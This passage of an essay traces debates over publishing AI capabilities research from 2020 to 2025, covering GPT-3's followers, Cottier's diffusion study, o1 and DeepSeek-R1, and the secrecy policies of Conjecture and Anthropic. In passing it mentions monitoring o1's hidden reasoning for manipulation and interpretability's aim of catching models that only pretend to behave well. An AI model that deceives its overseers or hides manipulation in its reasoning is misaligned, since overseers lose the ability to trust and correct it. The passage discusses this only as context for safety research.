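
For a sceptic like nost, there was little left to hide. OpenAI had already published that error falls predictably with scale, and the frightening claim that this would soon produce AGI was unproven and perhaps false. But he still expected larger models to automate most routine work with language and to be "highly impactful, but banal". A company that believed only this would have a good reason to build them. Its money would pay for chips and trained engineers that AGI developers could use later, so even on the sceptics' view, talk of scaling carried some risk.

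### Second thoughts

In the spring of 2021, nine months after his post, Jones called it "shrill". No company had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute, and he now thought it very unlikely that one would do so within his forecast's outer limit of 18 months. He had mistaken his own extreme reaction to GPT-3 for a typical one. He was the only person he knew who had dropped everything to work on AI safety, even among people he would have expected to respond similarly. He still believed that companies could afford far larger models, but persuading the people with the money had proved much harder than he expected, and he wrote that he was "not unhappy about this".

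His experience is some evidence that public argument had very little effect on large companies at that stage. Thousands of programmers could have read the post, but in the next nine months no company publicly did what he had argued was affordable. A company might have been persuaded but told nobody, or needed more than nine months to buy chips and train a model. The post's effect also can't be separated from that of GPT-3 itself, which gave the same companies stronger evidence. Jones later joined Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021 that builds large AI models, and answered LessWrong readers' questions about its job openings.

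Gwern revised his opinion as competitors began scaling. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he recalled that people had first scoffed at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains. Half a year later, GPT-3's samples had impressed people for months and the paper had won a prize. By May 2022 several organisations had built their own GPT-3s, and both of Google's laboratories were prioritising scaling. That year he commented under Jones's post that he had not really expected otherwise, although in 2020 he had said that no amount of money could cure the competitors' lack of conviction. Wiener had predicted that once scientists knew a bomb was possible, others would build one within a few years. For models of GPT-3's size, that prediction was closer to what happened than Gwern's forecast.

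In 2022 he also predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He later judged this his most important error, because the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT panicked them into doing so. He called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957, and said nobody could have predicted it.

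In the original essay he asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people would calmly discuss models 100 times its size, trained on images and video as well as text and able to carry out thousands of tasks. The answer in an editorial note dated 19 October 2025 is "Roughly, yes." The note confirms that the race came, but it doesn't show that his essay or Jones's post helped start it. In his later account, the decisive factor was a product that millions of people could try for themselves.

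### What people did not write down

There is little written evidence of people holding back in 2020 and 2021. In Jones's thread, one reader doubted that Gwern's comment should get more attention, and one curator hesitated before promoting the post, but neither asked anyone to delete anything. People who decided not to post similar arguments left no trace there, so only later accounts can show how common that restraint was.

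Researchers also had reasons other than caution about AI to stay silent. In December 2020 Gwern observed that almost no researcher would say on the record what a model ten or a hundred times larger could do. He blamed a wish to stay respectable, which is the motive behind Bostrom's signalling hazard. Outsiders cannot tell whether a researcher is silent for fear of harming his reputation or for fear of helping a competitor.

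Ten months after Jones's second thoughts, Tomás B., another commenter on his post, described a gap between private and public opinion. Many of the engineers he had talked to at companies training models with more than 10 billion parameters seemed to expect AGI in five to ten years. He also believed that Leo Gao of EleutherAI favoured the more aggressive estimates in Cotra's report. Someone who appears to be Gao replied that he had skimmed the report and picked the forecast that felt most right to him, which he admitted was not rigorous. Nobody else can check the conversations Tomás B. reported, and he did not say why the engineers had not written down their views. He wanted people with very short timelines to post more about them, assuming it would be good for everyone to know how many others expected AGI soon.

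## How quickly others followed GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1, and what publicity contributed

People who want AI developers to publish less argue that each published advance shows competitors what to build next. GPT-3 offers a way to check this, because OpenAI described its method in May 2020 and other companies later built similar models. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, traced how they did it.

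### Who followed GPT-3, and when

Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of a GPT-3-like model, which takes at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, about a third of what GPT-3 took. He included the other two, which were clearly weaker, because he thought he could still learn from them. He spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022. He read public sources and questioned about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. When he had no published figure, such as for the cost of a training run, he made an estimate and usually gave a range that he was 90 per cent confident contained the true value.

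The table lists some of the models that followed. It counts months from 28 May 2020, when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, and its last column shows who could get a copy of the trained parameters.

| Model | Developer | Date | Months after GPT-3's paper | Who could get the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 0 | OpenAI |
| Gopher, trained | DeepMind | December 2020 | 7 | DeepMind |
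| HyperCLOVA, announced | Naver, a South Korean search company | May 2021 | 12 | Naver |
| Gopher, announced | DeepMind | December 2021 | 18 | DeepMind |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 23 | Researchers whom Meta approved |
| BLOOM | BigScience, a research collaboration | July 2022 | 25 | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | August 2022 | 26 | Outsiders, perhaps only with approval |

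DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 within seven months but published nothing about it for another year, so the lack of published rivals in 2020 was misleading.

Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3. Cottier counted a copy as successful if it had the same design and scored within 2 per cent of the original on the same tests, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary. OPT-175B only just qualified, scoring about 2 per cent lower on average over 14 tests. EleutherAI also tried to copy GPT-3, but could not get enough chips and stopped at a model with 20 billion parameters.

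Cottier estimates that Meta needed only 78 days to produce its trained model, including 33 days of training. For most of the 23 months, then, Meta either wasn't trying or was waiting for conditions to improve, so the delay doesn't show how hard GPT-3 was to copy.

### What held the followers back

The main obstacle for most groups was a lack of chips, followed by a lack of experienced engineers. Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, more than twice Gwern's figure, and that experiments and failed attempts brought the total to $49 million. He estimated that compute for an average project of this kind cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81. He was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly produced a similar model on its own in the two years after GPT-3.

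The claim that scaling works mattered most to the companies that already had the resources to act on it. Google and DeepMind had the chips, engineers and training text, but Cottier concluded that they had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably scale would improve it. Once they knew, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. Cottier thought nothing else OpenAI published about GPT-3 significantly affected them.

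Technical details helped much less. Cottier estimated that publishing all of a model's settings, such as its learning rate, saves a developer copying the model about 8 per cent of the compute cost. EleutherAI saved perhaps a month by adopting GPT-3's settings, but then lost about two months because nobody had released suitable training code. The same lack of code delayed Meta by only about two weeks.

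A general finding about how to train models can be far more useful than one model's settings. Cottier calculated that the corrected scaling laws DeepMind published in 2022 cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. He therefore argued that developers should think harder before publishing such insights than before publishing data, trained models or code. He suggested that researchers raise the issue privately with the leading laboratories, and guessed that there was a 20 per cent chance that this would lead the laboratories to publish one fewer insight of that importance each year.

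He said publicity about GPT-3's abilities did the most to speed up followers, more than donated compute or free software for training large models. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, gave EleutherAI free use of its chips, partly to test its hardware, and French research agencies provided €3 million of computing for BLOOM. Publicity can't replace this kind of support, but it can help groups like EleutherAI and the developers of BLOOM attract sponsors.

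### How much time publicity saved

Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have discovered the laws or built an equally capable model in about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He also guessed that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward Google's and DeepMind's work on larger models by about six months.

Cottier based these figures largely on how surprising GPT-3 was. He estimated that it appeared 11 months earlier than people would have expected, which was a weighted average of three very different answers. Past growth in training compute suggested about 25 months, the same trend with an allowance for unusually large projects suggested 2, and a researcher's offhand remark suggested 12. He gave half the weight to the 2-month answer. Equal weights would have given 13 months, so the estimate depends on his judgment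 of which method to trust.

He shortened the 11 months to six after considering what developers had told him. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, said that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had probably sped others up by about a year. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought it was impressive engineering but not surprising. These opinions are useful because all three people knew the work, but their recollections can't establish when similar models would have appeared without GPT-3.

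Cottier acknowledged that his estimates often span a factor of ten, that his cases come from one narrow field, and that many of his conclusions rest on reasoning and intuition instead of hard evidence. He also warned in his public database that most of its cells would remain empty. His study is still much better evidence than the forum arguments of 2020, because he asked people at the companies concerned.

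Cottier also thinks that delays in publishing probably slowed followers significantly, though he did not calculate by how much. OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper about four months sooner, and DeepMind its Gopher paper about nine months sooner. Both seem to have waited partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. OpenAI's four-month delay was a large share of the six months he thinks publication saved competitors, and it did not require permanent secrecy.

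### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as Cottier was finishing his study. Engineers at rival companies could learn little from ChatGPT. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern describes it as a somewhat improved version of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, with a more convenient web page. Google had already built large models, including LaMDA and PaLM.

By his account, Google changed what it wanted from its researchers. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and told DeepMind to concentrate on Gemini, a language model intended to beat ChatGPT. This ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model for many kinds of task. Publicity can therefore change which research a company does as well as how fast that research goes.

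Gwern was an outside observer and wrote the note with hindsight. He also thinks that a later model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 3, might have caused the same shock if ChatGPT had not. In that case ChatGPT only brought the panic forward, perhaps not by very long. But his account explains why companies that had seen the GPT-3 paper and built similar models still changed course after a product launch.

A rule against publishing methods would not have stopped others from following ChatGPT, since its users saw only its answers. OpenAI would have had to keep the product off the market. A reviewer checking the launch for dangerous information would probably have approved it, because by Gwern's account its popularity surprised even OpenAI.

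### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, and that o1 improved steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o.

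OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, problems or rewards used to train o1. It hid the model's reasoning from users and showed them a summary. Its reasons included user experience, "competitive advantage" and a wish to keep the reasoning unedited so that OpenAI could later monitor it for signs of manipulation. But OpenAI had told competitors that there was a second way to turn compute into ability, besides training larger models on more text, and that the second method was still working.

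Researchers elsewhere began trying to reproduce o1 almost at once. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* looked for clues in the company's few sentences about training. In *O1 Replication Journey*, published in October 2024, a team said that it did not expect to match o1 because it had too little information and too few resources. OpenAI's secrecy helped to provoke this open project, as the team complained that the lack of transparency was holding back progress and promised to release its own resources publicly.

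By November the team had found a shortcut called distillation. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) describes giving hard problems to o1 through OpenAI's paid service and training another model on the long answers. The team claimed to have surpassed o1's early version, but warned that a model trained this way is limited by the one it copies. A competitor could thus benefit from o1 without knowing how OpenAI had trained it.

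The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1's early version. DeepSeek made the trained model public and explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues. They began with a base model that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They then gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic for which a computer can check the answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and earned a reward, *r*, for each one that was correct and in the right format. An algorithm called GRPO scored each answer by comparing it with the rest of its group:

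*A* = (*r* − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers became much longer.

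This first version's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek repeated the process with some worked examples and further training. The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same exam. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 tests, though DeepSeek ran those tests itself.

Guo and colleagues do not mention o1 in their introduction. They present reinforcement learning as a way to avoid needing human-written examples of reasoning, which are costly and may limit what a model can discover. They took GRPO from DeepSeek's own earlier work. That is some evidence of independent research, but a company has little reason to advertise what it learned from a competitor. It is unclear from their account whether o1 persuaded DeepSeek to spend more on an idea it already had.

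Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it had proof that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, repeated the claim, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details of the evidence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and built them on other people's published work.

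Guo and colleagues acknowledged that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They denied deliberately including such material during the final phase of its training. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a researcher named Tunstall said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had avoided OpenAI's outputs, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 had shown that its published recipe was probably good enough without those outputs.

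OpenAI gained little time by being secretive about o1. DeepSeek may have copied o1's answers, in which case it used OpenAI's own product to get what the company had tried to hide. Otherwise, DeepSeek either worked out an adequate method within four months of learning that one existed or had already been working on it.

### Other reasons for fast following

Cheaper hardware would have helped followers even if OpenAI had never publicised GPT-3. The Nvidia chips that Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Cottier estimated that the compute for the final run of Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.7 million, a seventh of his estimate for GPT-3, and that Meta needed a core team of 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. Some of the saving came from publicly available software and advice, so earlier disclosures partly explain the fall in cost.

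DeepSeek also had resources that did not come from reading about o1. According to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, it started with a stockpile of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and used engineering tricks to train models efficiently. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was American export controls on chips, not funding. A developer that lacked those chips or a strong base model could have read the same announcement and been unable to act on it.

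Several groups may also have been working on the same idea. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released a mathematical reasoning model in November 2024, two months after o1, and a visual reasoning model in December. In January 2025, the month of R1's release, Moonshot claimed to match o1 in a report reposted by LongPort. Moonshot and DeepSeek used different training algorithms. The two companies could have reached similar results separately because both had already been working on the idea, or because both had seen OpenAI's announcement. The dates fit either explanation.

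Cottier thought independent discovery played no significant part in the case of GPT-3. He reasoned that nobody else announced a comparable model for a year, which he judged more than enough time to build one. But this argument has a gap, because DeepMind had trained Gopher by then without announcing it. Irving recalled that DeepMind was already scaling up, which suggests that some of its work would have happened anyway.

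Employees who change companies also take what they know with them, even if the research is unpublished. Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. One reader of Cottier's study guessed that the GPT-3 developers who had left for Anthropic matched the model internally by mid-2021.

DeepMind took seven months to train a better model than GPT-3, whose method OpenAI had published, while DeepSeek released a rival to o1 in four months even though OpenAI had hidden its method. If followers had needed detailed instructions most, hiding them should have lengthened the delay. The comparison fits Wiener's view that knowing a thing is possible is the most valuable part of the secret. But by 2024 many more companies had chips, trained staff and a reason to watch OpenAI closely, so they might have followed GPT-3 just as quickly if OpenAI had released it then. Nobody can observe how long followers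 would have taken without the announcements.

### Papers, products and forum posts

The GPT-3 paper reached specialists who could use its evidence, but nearly everyone else learned of GPT-3 through the product. For six weeks after the paper appeared, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their peak. They rose sharply after 11 July 2020 and peaked between 19 and 25 July, when early users were posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software. Cottier could not tell whether the paper, the excitement or inside knowledge prompted the companies' decisions. ChatGPT is the clearest case of a product changing companies' plans without a new method. Distillation made o1 itself a source of training data.

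There is no comparable evidence that forum posts sped anyone up. Outside commentary is not among the three main accelerating factors that Cottier identified, and the developers he quoted credited GPT-3 rather than essays about it. Jones published his post about an overhang on 27 July 2020, after searches had peaked, so it can't have caused the surge in searches. If all the publicity around GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by about six months, forum posts account for only part of that, and probably a small part, since the companies could test the claims about GPT-3 themselves.

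Commentary may matter more when a developer hides its method. *o1-Coder* (2024), an attempt to reproduce o1 for programming, relied partly on the "widely believed" view that OpenAI had trained o1 by combining reinforcement learning with ordinary training on text. But OpenAI had already mentioned reinforcement learning in its announcement, so public guesswork added little on this point.

Cottier studied developers, not the investors, founders and students who might have entered the field after reading the forums. A post could have influenced these people without appearing in any company's account of how it built a model. To find out, someone would have to ask them what they had read before deciding to enter the field, but Cottier interviewed AI governance researchers and people who had worked on large models.

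## Written secrecy policies and the vetting of ideas, 2020 to 2023

Cottier aimed his advice about publishing at the largest laboratories. Safety researchers faced a similar problem, because studying how to make AI safe sometimes reveals how to make it more powerful. Someone investigating why a language model gives false answers has to learn how the model works, and may notice a cheaper way to train it. MIRI had kept its research internal by default since 2018, but most safety researchers worked elsewhere and decided for themselves what to publish.

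### What Kosoy found missing

In September 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI safety, wrote on the Alignment Forum that the field needed an infohazard policy. She thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to work out alone which results to publish and what to do with the rest. Some organisations might have rules, but as far as she knew they did not share or coordinate them. She wanted a policy to give criteria for judging results, tell researchers whom they could ask for advice, and cover what to do with a dangerous result, such as whether to show it to a small circle or run experiments on it in secret.

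Kosoy did not want researchers to keep everything secret. She expected them to publish most results as long as no single group could build a safe AGI by itself, and thought the case for secrecy would grow stronger once one group might be able to.

One commenter proposed a test that assumes research adds to a stock of safety knowledge and a stock of capability, and that the outcome depends on which reaches some unknown threshold first. Under this test, a researcher who contributes a tiny share of the total should publish a result if it adds more safety per unit of capability than other people's research does. Kosoy replied that this goes wrong for someone who regularly produces good results. To put numbers on her point, suppose the rest of the world adds 10 units of safety and 100 of capability, and the researcher's other results add 20 and 10. The total is 30 to 110, a ratio of 0.273. A doubtful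 result that adds 2 and 10 has a ratio of 0.2, twice the rest of the world's, but publishing it lowers the overall ratio to 32 to 120, or 0.267, so the researcher would do better to hold it back. The test is also hard to use because nobody knows how to measure either quantity.

Another commenter cited a 1979 court case in which the US Department of Energy tried to stop a magazine from printing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put most of it together from accessible sources, and some of the data that the department called secret had already appeared in a students' encyclopedia. The attempted censorship convinced people that he was at least partly right. The commenter thought that instead of suppressing a worrying result, AI researchers could publish it quietly or under a pseudonym, because the field produces so many papers that an unadvertised one may go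 almost unread. Someone replied that a pseudonym might backfire if software that compares writing styles later exposed the author.

Kosoy suggested rating each result by how far it advances something that AI still lacks, how practical it is, and how much it would surprise people in the field. But this requires a list of what AI still lacks, and that list might itself be an infohazard. If researchers kept it secret, they could hardly debate it or teach it to newcomers.

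They also disagreed over who should write the rules. One commenter wanted machine-learning researchers in general to take part, since the rules would affect them. Kosoy said these were the people she wanted to withhold results from, and that she believed most of their work was actively harmful. Her policy would have been voluntary, though she thought people who promised to follow it might earn enough trust to hear unpublished results. She had said at the start that she did not have good answers, and nobody in the thread drafted a policy.

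### Conjecture's rules

Connor Leahy, who had once held back his copy of GPT-2, co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture in 2022. That July, Conjecture (2022) published its internal infohazard policy so that outsiders could hold it to the rules. It also hoped that organisations with similar rules could talk to one another more freely. Someone involved had earlier explained on the forum that the aim was to make any spreading of information intentional, not to make publishing as hard as possible.

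Employees had to assign each project to one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Only people named on a written access list | Every member and the coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Members of stated groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | Every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree to make it public |
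| Public | Anyone | Nothing, but Conjecture can't take it back |

The coordinator, Leahy, knew every secret. To add someone to a secret project, a member first spoke to the project lead and then gave all the other members a chance to object. Leahy settled disagreements and could veto an addition even when everyone else approved.

Conjecture justified the access lists with a calculation. If each of *n* people independently keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, the chance that nobody leaks is *p*^*n*. The table shows this chance for 30 people, the number Conjecture used, and for a team of five.

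| Chance that one person keeps every secret | Chance that all 5 do | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

The mathematics is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, except that leaks come from careless talk rather than bad judgment. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company will leak, but if each employee were 99 per cent reliable, they would stay safe about three times in four. It had not measured how reliable its staff were or said how long they had to keep quiet. Access lists also don't make a leak less likely if every employee has some secret to keep. If 30 people work in six teams of five, and each team has its own secret, the chance that somebody leaks something stays the same, but a careless person can give away only one secret. Leahy was the exception, because he could leak them all.

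Conjecture told employees to presume that five kinds of disclosure were hazardous. Three would give a competitor something new: code that trains networks faster, a technique that does so, or a specific theory that leads to such techniques. The other two would reveal that Conjecture had used a published technique to train networks faster, or that it was interested in doing so.

These last rules protect against attention hazards, since competitors who knew which published idea a capable team had picked out would not need to try the rest. The mention of secrecy in a French telegram had alerted Szilard in much the same way.

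All five examples are about training networks faster. None covers the claim that AGI is near, though Conjecture wrote in the same post that AGI was not many years off and that others were racing towards it. One commenter asked what policy to follow when trying to convince a friend that timelines are short. The rules did not address this directly. They would allow sharing the forecast but might forbid sharing any evidence for it that was an unpublished technique.

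### How an idea would go through the process

Suppose a Conjecture employee on a public project about how networks store facts thinks of an experiment that might also show how to train a network with less compute. If he thinks the experiment is very unlikely to show this and is useful for safety, he may discuss it normally. If he has any doubt, he takes it to the project lead or to Leahy, preferably in conversation, because Conjecture wanted staff to keep secrets out of writing where possible.

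He can then ask Leahy to open a secret project. Leahy must normally agree, and the burden of proof is on him if he wants to refuse. Leahy and the project lead discuss what the information covers, where it is already written down, who knows it and who should know it. They draw up an access list and move any existing notes to a folder that only people on the list can open.

A few weeks later the employee meets a researcher from another organisation who is excited about a nearly identical idea. He is allowed to listen and to say that Conjecture has secret projects, but he can't discuss his own, even if they may never meet again. Conjecture called this delay "a feature and not a bug". He can warn the other researcher about the danger only if he is sure that doing so won't give anything away.

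If the experiments show no way of saving compute, the project's members and Leahy can make it private and tell another safety group, provided they all agree. To publish it, they need every member to consent again and most of the outside advisers to approve. Conjecture was considering asking Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and John Wentworth, an independent safety researcher, to serve as advisers. If the experiments save compute, the project stays secret. Leahy may also make the original project secret, but he must do so quietly, since a sudden withdrawal would attract attention.

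Under Conjecture's policy, an employee who accidentally revealed a secret had to tell the project lead and Leahy before going back to the people who heard it. Conjecture promised leniency for mistakes and dismissal for deliberate leaks, including those by executives. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, or the next executive in line would if Leahy was the suspect.

Conjecture also warned employees not to brag about secrets to romantic partners, because each colleague would then have to trust everyone else's partner. It recognised that people who can't talk about their work may become isolated, and that isolation makes them more likely to leak. Two staff members volunteered to listen to anyone who was struggling.

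### Objections to the policy

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. He disliked requiring everyone's agreement in a company that needed to move fast, and thought one person should own the decision. He expected outside reviewers to take months over something that should take days, and suggested asking them to promise an answer within a month. He also thought at least two people should know all the secrets, because Leahy would find it hard to plan if he were the only one. Because a busy coordinator could hold up every project, he proposed deadlines, such as a same-day answer when someone asked to share a private project with a particular person.

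Another commenter pointed out that the more people knew a secret, the harder it became to release, because each of them had a veto. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, and Conjecture also required approval from outsiders. Conjecture knowingly erred toward secrecy, writing that it leaned conservative because a leak could be catastrophic.

That November, Roman Leventov was looking on LessWrong for a policy that would help someone decide whether a particular idea was hazardous, and why. When another user pointed him to Conjecture's policy, he replied that it was more of a process document. Apart from the five examples, it left the decision to project leads and the coordinator. He wondered whether Conjecture had private written criteria.

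Conjecture had answered Kosoy's questions about whom to ask and what to do with a dangerous result, but had barely addressed his first question, about criteria. An employee with a new theory of how networks learn would know whom to tell, but little about how that person would judge the theory. Conjecture may have said little about criteria partly because, as Kosoy had noticed, good criteria would point people towards the ideas worth hiding. It reduced the risk by telling staff to start any project that could conceivably advance capabilities as a secret one, so that poor criteria would mostly lead to too much secrecy rather than too little.

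Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) was still on its website in September 2025, with the same three levels and five examples. It no longer included the names of the proposed reviewers or a promise to write better guidelines for assigning levels after a few months' trial. Conjecture had also promised to review the policy every quarter, and one commenter had asked for a public follow-up after six months, while noting that any report might itself leak something. The policy's presence online is weak evidence that staff still follow it, and can't show whether it prevented any leaks.

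### Anthropic's line between safety and capabilities

Anthropic trains large models so that it can do safety research on them, and in the process it inevitably learns how to make them better. The company explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish research that improves AI systems at all kinds of tasks, because it did not want to speed up progress. It did publish methods for making models helpful, honest and harmless, and studies of whether those methods work.

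That line is hard to draw. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged that safety researchers often argued about whether developing it had been safety research, and said it believed so. One reader found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's caution over Claude, since much of the model's value might have come from such training. According to a statement that a LessWrong user quoted as Anthropic's, the company regarded no area of research as automatically safe to publish, weighed each release separately, and had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. Unlike Conjecture, it did not publish the details of that review.

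Anthropic kept its methods to itself but publicly made both claims that forum writers had worried about. It wrote that rapid progress was a predictable consequence of growing compute, and it expected the compute used for the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. It also put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that the facts behind this estimate were available to anyone.

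It also described how Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began offering Claude to others once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Releasing a chat product that summer might have alarmed Google a few months before ChatGPT did. This is the best argument for the delay, though it relies on Anthropic's own account of its motives and a guess about how Google would have behaved.

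A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up AI development by competing with each other. An employee had told the commenter that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front so that its research was relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. But Claude still seemed to the commenter to be an advance on what the public could use.

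This restraint over releases ended in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Critics said the company was advancing the frontier without admitting that it had changed its policy, but they disagreed over how much it had promised. Gwern recalled discussing the subject with Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, in October 2022 and getting the impression that Anthropic would release only its second-best models. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that the investor Dustin Moskovitz had a similar impression, but called it "not a hard public commitment". Another longtime member of the community had hardly heard of such a promise before Claude 3. A private understanding like this gives outsiders nothing definite to hold a company to, which was one reason Conjecture had given for publishing its rules.

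In July 2026, after Anthropic had stopped holding back products, its website still carried the passage about not publishing capabilities work. The same page linked to the launch of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic described as "a step change improvement". Competitors could learn from such a launch what was possible, but not how Anthropic had done it.

### Should researchers publish how networks work?

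Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the calculations a trained network performs. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect models that only pretend to behave well. In 2022 Anthropic published a study of induction heads, small mechanisms in a network that find an earlier passage similar to the current one and predict that the text will continue the same way. Under Anthropic's division of research, this counted as safety work, so the company could publish it.

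Other researchers then used the study to design new kinds of network. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines two of them, H3 and Hyena. When a text doubles in length, the calculations that link each word to the others roughly quadruple in a standard language model, but only slightly more than double in H3. H3's designers said that Anthropic's study had inspired a simplified model they used, and Hyena's designers thanked interpretability researchers for work that had made theirs possible. The case study concluded that the two designs would probably not shorten timelines much. In a comment there, a co-author of the main essay on publishing such research agreed that H3 should not change anyone's mind much, but said that worry about it on Twitter had helped prompt the essay.

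*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, 2023) proposed the kind of criteria that Leventov had found missing from Conjecture's policy. Hobbhahn and Chan asked how much a result would help safety and how much it would help people trying to make AI more powerful. A finding might improve a network directly, inspire someone else's design, as induction heads had, or help developers test changes faster. They considered fundamental insights into how networks work the riskiest to publish, because these might lead to new designs. They saw less risk in methods for detecting what a network represents, and very little in further examples of known mechanisms.

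Hobbhahn and Chan also treated publication as a matter of degree. A researcher could send a document to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about safety, release it as a paper, or present it at a large conference. Each step reaches more people, and a larger share of them want to build more powerful systems. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing risky work to trusted colleagues first and publishing other work widely. They warned that a forum post could spread beyond its intended audience, as Neel Nanda's work on how networks learn arithmetic did after he described it on Twitter.

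They thought the past was an unreliable guide to the risks of publishing. Interpretability had produced very few improvements in AI so far, but perhaps only because researchers still understood so little. They expected its usefulness for safety and for capabilities to rise together. A few publications would probably do most of the good or harm, so someone who had published five minor results without trouble should not assume that a major one would be safe.

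The researchers they consulted disagreed sharply. One thought people should publish almost all of this work, and that the risk was far down the list of things to worry about. Lucius Bushnaq expected that real success in understanding networks would also massively improve capabilities, and wanted the field to make honour-based secrecy agreements normal before it needed them. Soares, who had announced MIRI's policy, would have liked a large community whose members shared findings freely with each other but not with outsiders. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that work too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing. Nanda agreed that choosing a project mattered more than deciding whether to publish. He also saw many newcomers worrying about dangerous discoveries before they had finished a first project, and thought they were very unlikely to make such a discovery.

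A commenter objected to singling out interpretability, arguing that researchers in any field have good reason to withhold a result if they strongly suspect it will advance capabilities, but that being interpretability work is not reason enough. This is a fair point against general caution, and it fits Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to judge each project. It helps less with fundamental research, where a specific danger may become visible only after someone else has used the result.

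Another commenter considered Anthropic's work on the inner workings of language models excellent, but thought publishing it had been harmful because improving capabilities is easier than understanding networks. Nanda replied that such papers drew many able people into useful research. The commenter preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops, and wondered about an archive where authors could choose their readers. Small groups and independent researchers would have needed something like this, since they had no colleagues nearby to consult. But in 2024 Leake, who wanted people to stop publishing AI research altogether, still could not point to any infrastructure for sharing it privately.

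Interpretability research was largely open. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set out a public agenda for the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its contributors, including Bushnaq, Casper and Nanda, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and a number of safety organisations. The paper lists improved network design as one of the practical goals that better understanding might serve. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, goes further. It defends the field by pointing to the many fundamental improvements that came from studying attention, the part of a language model that links each word to the others, and urges researchers to look for more methods that lead from analysis to improvement.

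## The charge that secrecy damaged the field's judgment, 2019 to 2023

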